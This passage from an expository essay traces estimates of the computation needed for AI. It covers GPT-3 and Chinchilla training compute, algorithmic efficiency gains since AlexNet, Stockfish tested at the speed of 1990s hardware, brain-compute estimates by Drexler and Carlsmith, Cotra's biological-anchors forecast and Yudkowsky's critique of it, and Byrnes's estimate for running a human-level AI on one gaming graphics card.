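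Within months OpenAI had trained a far larger transformer, GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) showed that it could do many language tasks after seeing a few examples in its input. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters, so the total was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. This was about 600,000 times AlexNet's total.

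Running GPT-3 takes far less computation than training it. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos in 2008 had ample memory to run the finished model and was nominally fast enough to produce almost 3,000 tokens a second, but it would have needed nearly ten years to train it. This example does not prove the claim, since GPT-3 was far from superhuman in general, but it shows that a computer can be capable of running a system long before anyone knows how to build it.

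Later work revised parts of the scaling laws. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a tenfold increase in training compute should go mostly into a model five times as large, with only twice as much data. In 2022 DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists two DeepMind models trained with almost the same compute, about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests and needed only a quarter as much compute to run. These gains came from dividing the same training compute differently between model size and data.

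Kaplan and colleagues expected their formula to fail at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, because the loss it predicted would fall below what the amount of text allowed. They guessed that transformers might reach their best possible performance there, but said the figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Google's PaLM, from 2022, used nearly 30,000 petaflop/s-days, and larger models have kept improving since.

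### AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained AlexNet and got 79.1 per cent of pictures right within five guesses, slightly below the original. They then measured how much computation newer networks needed to match that score when trained on the same photographs. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network whose designers supplied the training figures, needed the least, 44 times less than AlexNet. It used about half as many operations per photograph and needed 4 passes through the photographs instead of 90, a 22-fold reduction.

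This improvement came from algorithms alone, and it was larger than the elevenfold gain that Hernandez and Brown expected from chips over the same seven years. The algorithmic gain would be 30-fold if one counted only AlexNet's first 62 passes through the training data, after which it had almost reached its final accuracy. Changing the networks' learning rate more smoothly during training often raised the measured savings by a factor of two to four.

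The result makes it possible to ask what a 1995 home computer could have learned. At 10⁸ FLOP/s, slightly more than the most a 90 MHz Pentium could do, the calculation is:

- 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP ÷ 44 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP
- 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP ÷ 10⁸ FLOP/s ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds
- 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3.6 years

With AlexNet's method, the same computer would need about 160 years. Better algorithms therefore cut the time greatly, though training would still be very slow. A direct count gives nearly the same total, 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This is 4 passes × 1.28 million photographs × 0.39 billion multiply-and-add steps per photograph, times six to count multiplications and additions separately and to include the computation for learning.

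A real 1995 computer would have taken longer, because programs rarely run near peak speed. At a tenth of peak speed, the training would have taken 36 years. EfficientNet-b0 has about five million parameters, which fill 20 MB at four bytes each, twice the memory of a typical machine then. Even shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, the photographs take up about 180 GB, while a home computer's disk held about 1 GB. Nobody had yet collected such photographs in 1995.

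Running the network would have been much easier than training it. AlexNet needs about 1.5 × 10⁹ FLOP to label one photograph, which would take the 1995 machine 15 seconds. Hernandez and Brown report that a later network, ShuffleNet, matched AlexNet's accuracy but needed 18 times less compute to run, which would cut the time to under a second.

The 44-fold figure also excludes the compute used to find the better network. EfficientNet's designers partly relied on architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs. OpenAI estimated that an early search of this kind, which trained 12,800 small networks, used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 4,000 times the compute used to train AlexNet. EfficientNet used a different search, so the number is only an illustration, but it shows how a network that takes little compute to train can require a great deal of compute to discover.

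Many ideas needed far less computing power. An appendix to OpenAI's analysis lists influential results that people got with modest computation, including the first transformer. The table shows how long training would take on the same 1995 computer, ignoring that it had too little memory.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at 10⁸ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, a method for generating data (2013) | under 5 × 10¹⁴ | under 2 months |
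| DQN, which learned to play Atari games (2013) | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 9 months |
| AlexNet's accuracy with the 2019 method | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 years |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 160 years |
| First transformer (2017) | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 2,400 years |
| Early architecture search | 2 × 10²¹ | 600,000 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100 million years |

A patient programmer with the right idea could have demonstrated the first two methods in 1995. These totals are for single training runs, though, and a researcher still looking for the right idea usually needs many runs.

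Hernandez and Brown think their 44-fold gain understates what algorithms contributed, because it counts only improvements made after AlexNet reached its accuracy, not those that first made that accuracy feasible. They suggest that the Atari program, scaled up, could easily have needed more than a thousand times as much computation to play Go as well as AlphaGo. In translation, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less training computation. The earlier system used a different kind of network, so design can matter a great deal even if the proportions of a transformer do not. But these are all tasks where people had invested heavily and made obvious progress. Hernandez and Brown say the gains could be small for other tasks, such as certain kinds of reasoning.

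### Drexler's comparison with the brain

Once neural networks could do some human tasks about as well as people, researchers could use them to estimate the brain's computing power. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, did this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He asked whether a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, exceeded the brain's basic functional capacity.

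Drexler's method resembles Moravec's. He takes a network that does a narrow task well and works out how many FLOP/s it needs to match human pace. Then he guesses what share of its activity the brain would need for the same task, and divides the FLOP/s figure by that share to get an estimate for the whole brain.

| Task | Network's FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
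|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting ten images a second into 1,000 classes | 10¹⁰ | 1/1,000 | 10¹³ |
| Transcribing speech | 10⁹ | 1/1,000 | 10¹² |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10¹¹ | 1/100 | 10¹³ |

The $150,000 machine has 100 to 1,000 times the brain's capacity by these figures, and ten times by Moravec's estimate. All of these are functional estimates, and they cover only the computing power needed to run a system, not to train it.

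Drexler acknowledges that the weakest part of his comparison is the estimate of how much of the brain each task uses. No nervous system does exactly what these networks do. The visual cortex extracts features much as an image network does, but it also responds to attention and context, and nobody can cleanly separate the part that sorts images. He argues that the estimates don't have to be precise, because the machine would fall short of the brain only if sorting images took less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain. If activity is spread evenly, that is about 800,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a honey bee has. Drexler finds such a small share implausible, and for this one task he is probably right.

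Extending the estimate from these tasks to the whole brain is harder. Drexler could only use tasks that networks already did well in 2019, and those may need unusually little computation. He had no network that planned a research project or learned a trade, so he could not measure how much computation those take. He also deliberately left out the formation of long-term memories. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave functional estimates less weight for similar reasons in his 2020 report on the brain for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He was unsure what the relevant part of the visual cortex is doing and how much computation fully replicating the functions would take.

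Drexler thought that training could be quick too. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the image and speech networks would take hours to train and the translation system weeks, compared with the years a child needs. This did not hold for broader systems. GPT-3 appeared the following year, and his machine, about as fast as Roadrunner, would also have needed about ten years to train it. Drexler allowed for this possibility, noting that developers can use much bigger machines for training and spread the cost over any number of copies. But then the claim that one affordable computer is enough applies only to running the system. Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy also separates running such systems from creating and training them, which it calls "a substantial further challenge".

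### What the extra computation was for

The growth in training compute has two explanations. One is that intelligence needs this much computation. Rich Sutton's well-known essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) makes a similar argument, that general methods which exploit more computation beat human ingenuity in the long run. The other explanation is that researchers did not know how to design an intelligent system, so they used computation to find one by training.

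AlexNet's programmers did not specify what a dog's ear looks like. Training adjusted the network's parameters, about 60 million of them, over ninety passes through the photographs until useful detectors emerged. Within seven years, other researchers had found networks that matched its performance with one forty-fourth of the computation. This fits McCarthy's view that heavy computation was a sign that programmers had not understood the problem. OpenAI's analysts similarly conceded that massive compute "sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms".

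But even a 44-fold saving would only cut GPT-3's training time on the 1995 machine from 100 million years to a little over two million. Researchers mostly trained larger systems, which did things that smaller ones could not, instead of using better algorithms to make do with less hardware. Both explanations may be partly true if the computation needed for a fixed level of ability soon falls sharply while each new level still takes a record amount. The record runs would then measure how hard it is to reach a new ability for the first time, but would be poor evidence of the least computation that could produce it.

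The second explanation allows that an existing computer could run a small, efficient mind, but it also raises a problem for defenders of the claim. If people needed hundreds of thousands of times more computation because they didn't know how to design such a system, then hardware helped them make discoveries, and an old computer would have been a very poor tool for finding the algorithm. This supports Moravec's 1976 argument that faster machines let researchers try more ideas. It also counts against the strongest version of the claim, in which the same modest computer is enough both to find the algorithm and to run it.

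## 2013 to 2021: modern programs tested on old hardware

Chess allows a fairly direct test of whether old computers lacked only the right program. Anyone can take a recent chess program, limit it to the number of positions an old processor could have searched, and see how well it plays.

### How a chess program works

A chess engine, the program that chooses the moves, has two main parts. The search tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, which produces a branching tree of possible games. The evaluation scores the positions at the ends of the branches, using factors such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the kings. The engine assumes that both players will pick the best moves for themselves, works backwards through the tree and plays the move with the best outcome.

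The search tree grows very quickly. In *Hardware vs Software*, a thread on a computer chess forum, one member says that an engine that examines every move has about 40 branches at each level. Alpha-beta pruning cuts this to about 6 by ignoring the remaining replies to a move once the engine finds one that makes the move worse than another it has already examined. The same member says further pruning lowered the number to 4 in the early 1990s and later to 2.

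The Elo scale measures playing strength from the results of games. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should average this many points per game:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

An advantage of 100 Elo points therefore means an average score of 0.64, and 400 points means 0.91. AI Impacts concludes, from the records of a Swedish association that rates chess programs, that the best program's rating passed the highest human rating in 2006. Nine years earlier, Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, whose rating was about 2850, but winning one match does not prove that it had the higher rating.

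### Stockfish at the speed of a 486

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, LessWrong member hippke (2020) ran the test with Stockfish 8, a free engine from 2016. hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish played slower versions of itself and, for calibration, a series of older engines. hippke approximated the speed of old computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could search in a game, and used old benchmarks to convert each limit into a processor speed.

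On 2019 hardware, Stockfish had a rating of about 3400. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level when the computer ran at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a home computer chip from 1994, runs about 70 million. With the right program, a home computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

Deep Blue had 30 processors running at 120 MHz and 480 custom chess chips. Moravec estimated that it was equivalent to a general-purpose machine running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, which is about 40,000 times the speed of the 486. This supports McCarthy's complaint that such programs used computation to make up for what their programmers had not understood. hippke estimates that Stockfish needs only two to three orders of magnitude less computation, because the comparison is with ordinary PC programs of the time, which needed much less than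 Deep Blue.

The test gave Stockfish 1 GB of memory, which hippke admitted in the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang* was "almost unheard of" on a 486. This probably made little difference to the result, since hippke later reported that the amount of memory Stockfish has for storing search results changes its rating by only a few points.

The exact year is less certain. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, from July 2021, hippke used measurements of how many positions Stockfish searches per second on old processors instead of converting from instruction rates, which moved the date from 1994 to 1997. PC programs of the time did not reach the same level until about 2006, so the better program was worth roughly nine years of hardware progress.

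But the measurements in that post seem to allow an earlier date. Stockfish was rated 2802 when it searched 68,000 positions per move and 2977 when it searched 137,000, so Kasparov's level lies between the two. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200 positions a second, so it would have needed at most 22 seconds per move to reach that level. Kasparov and Deep Blue had an average of three minutes per move. By the same arithmetic, a 386 from 1989 would have needed at most 137 seconds, though Stockfish might not have fitted into its memory. An ordinary home computer of the mid-1990s therefore seems to have been fast enough.

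The slower the computer, the more strength a chess program loses when its speed is halved again. When hippke halved the number of positions Stockfish searched per move from 17.5 million, it lost only 14 Elo points. In the last halving, from 8,500 to 4,300, it lost 335. hippke suspects that better algorithms will not save more than three orders of magnitude on a machine like the 486, because "there is only so much you can do" on very slow hardware. But this is a guess about what future programmers can achieve, since the experiment tested only Stockfish and cannot rule out a better program.

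### Why the order of comparison matters

Christiano wanted to know how much of the progress in chess came from better software and how much from faster computers. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, pointed out that programmers also adapt their software to the computers they have. He proposed two matches to separate these effects:

- Run the old engine on old hardware, and find how little computation the new engine needs to beat it.
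- Run the new engine on new hardware, and find how much computation the old engine needs to beat it.

He later gave rough answers to a similar question in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Using hippke's graphs, he compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the engine that won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995. With modern algorithms, a competitor could have won that championship while spending about 50 times less on computation. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, the saving would have been far more than 1,000-fold. Measured this way, hardware improved several times as much as software.

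Nearly all the credit goes to software if the goal is instead to play as well as the best programs of 2015. Christiano wrote that one "basically just can't" scale the old algorithms up that far.

The forum's figures for branching show how this can happen. Suppose an old engine has four branches at each level, a new one has two, and each can search about a million positions. The old engine can then search 10 levels ahead (4¹⁰) and the new one 20 (2²⁰). At 10 levels, the new engine needs only 2¹⁰ positions, about 1,000 times fewer than the old one. At 20 levels, the old engine needs 4²⁰, about a million times more than the new one. The measured improvement is therefore about a thousand times larger at 20 levels than at 10. This is a scale-dependent gain, an improvement that saves more computation the larger the system is. Another member of the forum objected that an engine that prunes more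 plays worse at the same depth, which would make real gains smaller than in this example.

One reader of Christiano's comment fitted a simple formula to the graph by eye, ignoring all constants. If a program's rating is log(log *C*) + *t*, where *C* is its computation and *t* is time, and *C* grows as *eᵗ*, then the rating rises at a rate of 1/*t* + 1. The 1/*t* comes from hardware and the 1 from software, so hardware contributes more early on and software more later, even though both advance steadily by their own measures.

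The first comparison is the relevant one for the claim that old computers suffice, because it shows what a better program could have done on the old machine. A fiftyfold saving is large, but a 1995 Pentium would need a millionfold saving to match Moravec's estimate for the brain. The fiftyfold figure may be too low, because Stockfish's developers mostly test it on modern computers, and hippke thinks that adapting it to older ones could gain another factor of "a few". Chess programmers had also been at work for about four decades by 1995 and had probably found many of the largest savings already. General AI's largest savings may still have been ahead, since nobody had one to improve.

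Christiano had also asked for the second match, and hippke tried to run it. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke set Rebel 6, an old commercial engine, against Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match could not show how much weaker it was. hippke was able to measure the difference between engines over a shorter period. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021, while affordable processors became only about eight times as fast. hippke concluded that algorithms accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of the gain in rating. These games were all very fast, and the newer version also benefited from a neural network.

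### Computation spent before the game

Modern engines also contain the results of computation that nobody could have run in the 1990s. Christiano's post on chess engines mentions libraries of opening moves, tables of solved endgames, and rules of thumb learned from very large numbers of games. He wanted to exclude from the test any that took more computation to produce than the old engine's programmers could have had.

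Opening books and endgame tables are easy to leave out, and hippke played the games between the two versions of Stockfish without them. They would not have helped much. According to hippke, the tables for all endgames with up to seven pieces take up 140 TB and add about 50 Elo points.

What developers learned from testing is much harder to remove. Stockfish's team tests code changes by playing thousands of fast games. A desktop computer of 2020, searching 7.8 million positions a second, takes about 17 hours to play a thousand one-minute games. The 75 MHz Pentium would need almost two and a half years to search the same number of positions. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 partly because it has no neural network, but it still benefited from years of such testing. Its developers could hardly have done that work on the 1994 computer, even though the finished program could have run on it.

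Neural networks further widen the gap between the computation needed to run a program and the computation needed to develop it. hippke estimates that Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a neural network, would reach about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, though Stockfish 8 needs only half as much computation for that. Someone would first have to train the network on modern hardware. A commenter on Christiano's post gives a similar example from Go. The engine KataGo plays at the rank of a strong amateur on a single processor core while evaluating only one line of play per move, and older Go programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters of computers. The commenter attributes most of the improvement to hardware that made it practical to train the networks, since the search methods were old.

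### Six kinds of algorithm

Chess might be unusual. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected evidence on how quickly other algorithms had improved and found that the gains from better algorithms were generally 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from better hardware. The table lists chess and Go separately, although she counts them as one domain.

| Domain | Rate of improvement | Contribution of hardware |
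|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions) | 5 to 15% a year in competitions | small, since the hardware changed little |
| Chess | about 50 Elo points a year for four decades | about half, but very uncertain |
| Go | about one handicap stone a year for three decades | about half |
| Factoring large numbers | record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | unclear, as computation grew 10,000-fold |
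| Physics simulations | exponential growth in effective speed | about half |
| Mixed integer programming (finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers) | speed of some programs doubled every year | none, since the tests used the same hardware |
| Machine learning | shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | no estimate |

Chess looks fairly typical, but some domains differ a lot from it. Grace quotes a report on simulations of magnetic materials, which says that faster computers sped them up a thousandfold between 1970 and 1995 and better methods sped them up a further ten-million-fold. A saving of that size in general AI would be more than enough for the 1995 Pentium, if Moravec's estimate is right. Grace is cautious about such cases because the report was meant to win support for large simulations and its writers probably picked impressive examples.

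Her data on satisfiability also show faster progress on problems that took longer to solve. Among industrial and hand-made problems, solving time fell by about 9 per cent a year for those that had taken less than a second and by 24 per cent a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds. If this pattern is common, measurements on large problems will exaggerate how much a better algorithm helps a small computer.

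Grace warns that people notice algorithms that have improved quickly, and that whatever is easy to measure may improve faster than the abilities people care about. A commenter on Christiano's post makes the same complaint about chess, which researchers like to study because it has a long record of steady progress. The commenter thinks a single paper has cut the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude in some fields, while nearly all the progress in others came from hardware, but doesn't name any examples.

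Later research attributes more of the progress to hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) finds that computing power explains 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Steady gains in these fields required exponential growth in computation. Grace's report also predates most of the progress in deep learning, including the 44-fold reduction in the computation needed for image recognition.

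### From chess to general intelligence

PCs in 1994 were fast enough to play chess like Kasparov, but no program yet existed that could do it. An observer could have wrongly concluded that the hardware was too slow, and people could make the same mistake about AGI.

But small computers are unusually well suited to chess. The rules fit on a page or two, and a program can use them to work out exactly where any sequence of moves leads, without knowing anything about the outside world. Every game has a clear result, so developers can check automatically whether a change to the program helps. Scientists and managers have to act on incomplete information and may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. They also need far more knowledge, and a better search algorithm cannot replace facts that don't fit into memory. hippke expects such limits in many other tasks and says that nobody could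 run a self-driving car on an Atari, however good the algorithm.

Chess shows that people are poor judges of how much computation a task needs. Christiano compared chess with insect brains on the 80,000 Hours (2018) podcast to illustrate this. People had thought chess was very hard because players feel that they are using all their intelligence. But the comparison covers only the computation needed to run the program, and leaves out the computation it took to train a network to play so well.

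In the interview quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Christiano guesses that AIs at about the level of a crow, which would need very little compute, could do a significant part of people's intellectual work, and that another significant part needs a lot more sophistication. He does not conclude that all thinking takes as little compute as chess.

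## 2020 to 2023: brain-based forecasts, a 1982 chip and one gaming card

Nobody had a general AI to slow down and test, as hippke had done with Stockfish, so people who wanted to know how much computation one might need went back to the brain. In 2020 Carlsmith published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy that compared four ways to estimate it:

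- The mechanistic method counts the events at neurons and synapses and multiplies by the FLOP it takes to imitate each one.
- The functional method starts from a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scales up, as Moravec did with the retina.
- The limit method uses the brain's power consumption and the Landauer limit to work out the most bits it could be erasing each second.
- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information between their parts.

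*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* goes through Carlsmith's figures for the mechanistic method. Carlsmith took 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The FLOP per spike accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude in this range, because neuroscientists disagree about how much of what happens inside a neuron matters.

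Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. The Roadrunner supercomputer reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, so if his central figure is right and memory was also sufficient, the mildest version of the claim had been true for over a decade. However, "more likely than not" expresses only modest confidence in that figure.

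### From a brain to a date

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used such figures to forecast when people could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To get from running compute to training compute, she multiplied three numbers:

training compute = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds of thinking per training example × number of examples

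Yudkowsky later summarised her typical values as 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (ten times Carlsmith's central figure) and 10¹³ examples. If each example takes one second of computation, as predicting the next word might, the total is 10²⁹ FLOP, about 300,000 times what GPT-3 used. But a system learning to carry out long projects may need to work for much longer before it gets feedback. With an hour per example, the total is about 4 × 10³² FLOP, and with a year, about 3 × 10³⁶.

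Cotra was unsure which of these was right, so she combined them with several other "biological anchors". One was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for thirty years. Another was the total computation performed by all animal brains in evolutionary history, more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, then projected how fast spending on training, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms would change. This gave a median date of around 2050.

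In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviews the forecast's accuracy. The strange anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Using only the brain anchor with examples that last hours to days barely changes the date. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but she badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, whereas the gain was about 200 per cent according to later data from the research group Epoch.

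She had taken her rate mainly from the 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown measured on AlexNet, which implies that the computation needed halves every 16 months. She then slowed it down out of a sensible worry that researchers can tune their methods directly for an image-recognition test but not for a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. She said she had spent less time on this number than on any other.

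With the faster rate and somewhat faster growth in hardware, the industry's effective training compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and under 12 years at 10.7-fold. A similar model by Tom Davidson, rerun with Epoch's numbers, puts AGI in 2030.

### An unknown function

Yudkowsky had a more basic objection, which he set out in the 2021 dialogue where he debates an imaginary Moravec. In his view, the date of AGI depends on three things:

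- *H*(*t*), the computing power available at time *t*, which people can graph
- *K*(*t*), what people know about building minds at time *t*, which nobody knows how to measure
- *R*(*K*), the computing power it takes to build AGI with that much knowledge, about which people know almost nothing

AGI becomes possible when the available hardware, *H*(*t*), is at least as large as the hardware required at the current level of knowledge, *R*(*K*(*t*)). *R* falls as knowledge grows, but nobody knows by how much. Studying the brain gives one data point about evolution's method, which was very different from an engineer's.

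Suppose that computers are a thousand times too slow to match a brain and double in speed every two years. A forecaster who relies on this comparison will predict AGI in twenty years. If someone finds a method in the fifth year that needs a thousandth of the computation, AGI could arrive fifteen years early. If nobody has a workable method by the fortieth year, AGI still won't exist, even though computers will have been fast enough since the twentieth.

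Yudkowsky compares this with electrical power. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everybody can see that chips and brains use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing them by computation seems reasonable only because people don't know how either would use it.

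Yudkowsky also objects to assuming that better algorithms reduce the computation needed at a steady rate. If it halved every two or three years, programs built with 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. He finds this absurd, because in 2006 people could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. The leading 2007 entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged the outputs of 107 separate models. Its builders had no standard way to put all that computation into one better model.

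### What the forecasters could answer

Yudkowsky's dialogue includes replies he wrote for Open Philanthropy. One is that Cotra's model already includes progress in algorithms. Another is that her figure is at least a soft upper limit, because if a brain-sized network trained at enormous expense would work, a better idea can only make AGI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky answers that such a network might not work at all.

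His imaginary opponents then object that if the method might fail, the true requirement could be higher than Cotra's figure, so he can't also call that figure a predictable overestimate. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" in this. He retreats to two separate claims, that the brain figure gives very little information about dates and that, on his own view of AI, her dates are too late.

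Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, published a real reply. He valued the forecast mainly for putting rough bounds on the date, much less for pinpointing it. The organisation also used other methods. A commenter with some inside knowledge recalls in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that another of its reports implied a significantly later date and a third implied a significantly earlier one.

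Events since then have supported Cotra's method more than Yudkowsky's criticism of it. As Alexander notes, progress after 2020 came largely from bigger data centres, and better algorithms acted much like a multiplier on hardware, though a larger one than Cotra had assumed. By early 2026 no new approach had replaced deep learning. Yudkowsky had also suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, but its successors improved much further, although their developers changed the training as well as the size. He was right that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's median suggested. He argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better before 2050, and so far the first has happened.

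The objection is about dates, but it also affects what brain figures can show about existing computers. If *R* can fall far below the brain's own requirement, a brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can't show that a slower machine is too slow. It doesn't show that the slower machine is fast enough either, because *R* is an unknown function and may level off anywhere.

### A superintelligence and an Intel 286

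In a written conversation from late 2021, Yudkowsky said where he thought the gains from better algorithms might level off. The conversation was one of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). He and Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance, were discussing whether governments could control AI as they control nuclear material. Ngo asked how much people could get out of existing hardware through better algorithms alone, and mentioned the 44-fold gain on AlexNet.

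Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence "can probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", perhaps with worse fine motor control. Ngo explained that he meant something like a decade of work by human researchers. Yudkowsky then said he wouldn't be surprised if the furthest people could ever get was "AGI on a home computer from 1995". He didn't know whether getting fairly close would take more like a hundred years or a thousand.

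These conditions greatly change the meaning of the remark about the 286. Even with a superintelligent programmer, Yudkowsky says only "probably", and the program would match a person without surpassing one. He expects much less of human programmers. He doesn't discuss training the mind on either machine or give a figure for Ngo's decade.

A hundred years is slow compared with the AlexNet result. Starting from Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, programmers who cut the required computation by a factor of 44 every seven years would reach the level of the 1995 Pentium in about 26 years and the 286 in about 34. Yudkowsky must therefore expect either that savings will become much harder to find or that the work will start from a much less efficient program than Moravec imagined. The second is quite plausible, since nobody had a general AI of any size in 2021.

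His more immediate worry was a sudden change of method. He thought governments that controlled the chips used for training might keep AI contained through seven years of ordinary progress, but they might have to control individual graphics cards after another change as large as the start of deep learning. Ngo doubted that deep learning had been such a sudden change, because neural networks seemed to him to have improved fairly continuously for decades.

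### Catching a ball at 12.5 MHz

Byrnes knew of no written justification for the remark about the 286, but he found an objection to it in a forum comment. The commenter imagines a robot that must catch a ball thrown from 10 to 15 feet away. The robot takes three greyscale pictures, each 320 by 240 pixels, finds the ball in all of them and works out its path. Its processor is a 286 running at 12.5 MHz, so one clock tick lasts 80 nanoseconds.

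Suppose the program applies a simple filter that combines each pixel with its eight neighbours:

- 9 multiplications at 13 ticks each and 9 additions at 7 ticks each = 180 ticks per pixel
- 180 ticks × 80 nanoseconds = 14.4 microseconds per pixel
- 14.4 microseconds × 76,800 pixels ≈ 1.1 seconds per picture

The 286 would take 3.3 seconds to process three pictures, and by then the ball has landed. Even this is an underestimate, because it ignores moving numbers in and out of the processor and counts only one filter, while finding a ball generally takes more. At thirty pictures a second, the chip would have time for roughly one instruction per pixel.

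Another commenter, who had written vision software by hand, replied that a competent programmer wouldn't filter the whole picture. Engineers were already sorting tomatoes by computer in 1985, with methods that looked at single pixels. His own example was a program that follows a tennis match. It could find the nearer player by checking one pixel in every block of sixteen, or 4,800 in all. After that it would examine only a small rectangle around the player, then the arm, the racket and the ball.

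He had once used this kind of cropping to speed up a program from 8 pictures a second, using all of a processor, to 30 pictures a second, using 5 per cent of it, which is about 75 times less work per picture. He pointed out that people do something similar, since they see sharply in only about one degree of their field of view.

Even the crude filter takes only 0.07 seconds on 4,800 pixels, so the objection doesn't prove that a 286 could never catch a ball. But the reply doesn't show that a 286 could see as well as a person. Following one known object against a plain court is far easier than making sense of an unfamiliar street, where there is no way to tell in advance which pixels to skip. We also can't infer much about reasoning from either calculation.

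Memory is a harder limit. A 286 can address at most 16 MB, and Byrnes points out that even a superintelligence couldn't fit more information than that into it. He suspects the world is too complicated for 16 MB of knowledge to be enough. A program can sometimes recompute facts instead of storing them, but he thinks the 286 is too slow for that to make up the difference.

If a person permanently stores 100 bits a second, a rate Byrnes considers if anything too high, 16 MB holds about 16 days of experience. A disk would help, since a typical home computer of 1995 had one of about 1 GB, enough for nearly three years at the same rate. But a program could consult a disk of that period only about a hundred times a second. The objection is therefore stronger for the 286 than for the 1995 machine, and in both cases its strength depends on how much a capable mind has to know.

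### Byrnes's estimate for one graphics card

Byrnes thought the argument about old machines made little practical difference. If a human-level AI can run on a gaming computer that anybody can buy, governments will find it extremely hard to control, whether or not it can also run on a 286. He therefore asked whether a PC with one RTX 4090 could run an AI that invents new science as well as John von Neumann did.

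He starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and lowers the numbers:

| Quantity | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1, probably near 0.1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

Byrnes rejects the higher synapse count because it comes partly from an unexplained number in a talk and partly from a calculation that assumes every neuron has as many connections as the large cells of the cortex. For the last factor, he points to a model of those large cells in which the branches that receive signals mostly do simple logic, such as "fire if this and that input are both active". A computer might do that with much less than one FLOP per spike, although he strongly suspects that the branches also do other things.

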